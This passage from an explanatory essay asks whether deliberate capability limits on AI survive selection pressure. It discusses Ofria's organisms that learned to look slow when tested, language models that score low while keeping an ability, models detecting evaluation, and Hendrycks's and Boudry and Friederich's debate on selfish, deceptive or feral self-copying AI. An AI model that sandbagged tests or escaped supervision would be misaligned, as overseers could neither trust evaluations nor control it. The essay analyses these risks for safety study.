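Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. The organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. One that skipped them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and if it survived, it could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

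Selecting for low scores favoured organisms that performed poorly in the test, but their ability outside it kept growing. None of them needed to understand that it was being tested. A language model would have more information to act on. Eicher notes that Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models often detect when someone is evaluating them.

Selection for low scores can produce models that lack an ability or models that have it but answer wrongly, probably depending on which is easier to reach from the starting model. A pretrained model already has the ability, so a small change that makes it answer wrongly may be enough for it to be selected. This is consistent with the earlier unlearning experiments, in which models that had stopped showing a skill recovered it much faster than other models learned it for the first time. Once a model scores low, there is no pressure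 to remove the unused ability, because a network gains little by forgetting it. Selecting models before they acquire the ability would avoid this problem, but at that stage they all score low, so the test can't distinguish between them.

### Whether a limit would survive competition

Even if one developer produces a real limit, others may still offer systems without it. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because they will exist in many versions, new versions will resemble old ones, and some will spread more than others. Companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to capable, lightly restricted systems will tend to outcompete more cautious rivals, so systems that are good at gaining influence will spread. Hendrycks is mainly worried that this will favour selfish and deceptive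 behaviour, but his argument also implies selection against cognitive limits that make a system less competitive.

How fast a limit would disappear depends on how much it matters to whoever chooses. Suppose half the systems in use have the limit, and that in each generation people adopt limited systems 95% as often as unlimited ones. After 20 generations, the ratio of limited to unlimited systems is

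0.95^20 ≈ 0.36,

so limited systems make up about 26% of the total. If the disadvantage is only 0.1%, their share is still above 49%. A cap on computing power would presumably put off nearly every customer, whereas few would ever notice a gap in virology. A model that is bad at attacking software is an intermediate case, because the same skills help with ordinary programming.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* They grant that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more intelligent agents direct it, the less it resembles the blind process that made wild animals selfish. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people breed for traits they want, such as docility. Even fierce competition between companies need not favour selfish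 machines if customers want obedient ones. In the example with 20 generations, a 5% preference *for* the limit would raise the share of limited systems from half to about 73%.

Hendrycks's defenders can answer that people choosing AI systems, like breeders, select for what they measure, which may differ from what they want. For example, tests that rewarded guessing favoured models that confidently stated falsehoods, even though intelligent people with foresight designed the tests and chose the models, and hardly any of them wanted this result. A customer who prefers a safely limited system has the same difficulty, because the limit doesn't show in ordinary use and a system may score low on a test of an ability it still has.

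The same example supports Boudry and Friederich's argument. Researchers identified the fault in the tests and proposed a different rule, which no blind process could do. OpenAI also released a model that declined about half of SimpleQA's questions, even though this lowered its accuracy below an older model's. Developers can therefore accept a lower score for a trait they value, at least when the loss is a couple of points. It is less clear whether they would accept a large loss while their rivals did not, which is the case Hendrycks has in mind. A law that bound every developer would change the answer by removing systems without deliberate limits from the competition.

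Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral" and copied themselves without human supervision, selection among them would be Darwinian in the full sense and could be very dangerous. A copy that spread faster because it had lost its limit would then become more common, whatever anyone preferred. Ofria's organisms already copied themselves, and he could hold them back only by monitoring the whole population and deleting the fast ones, which he could do because they all ran on a computer he controlled.
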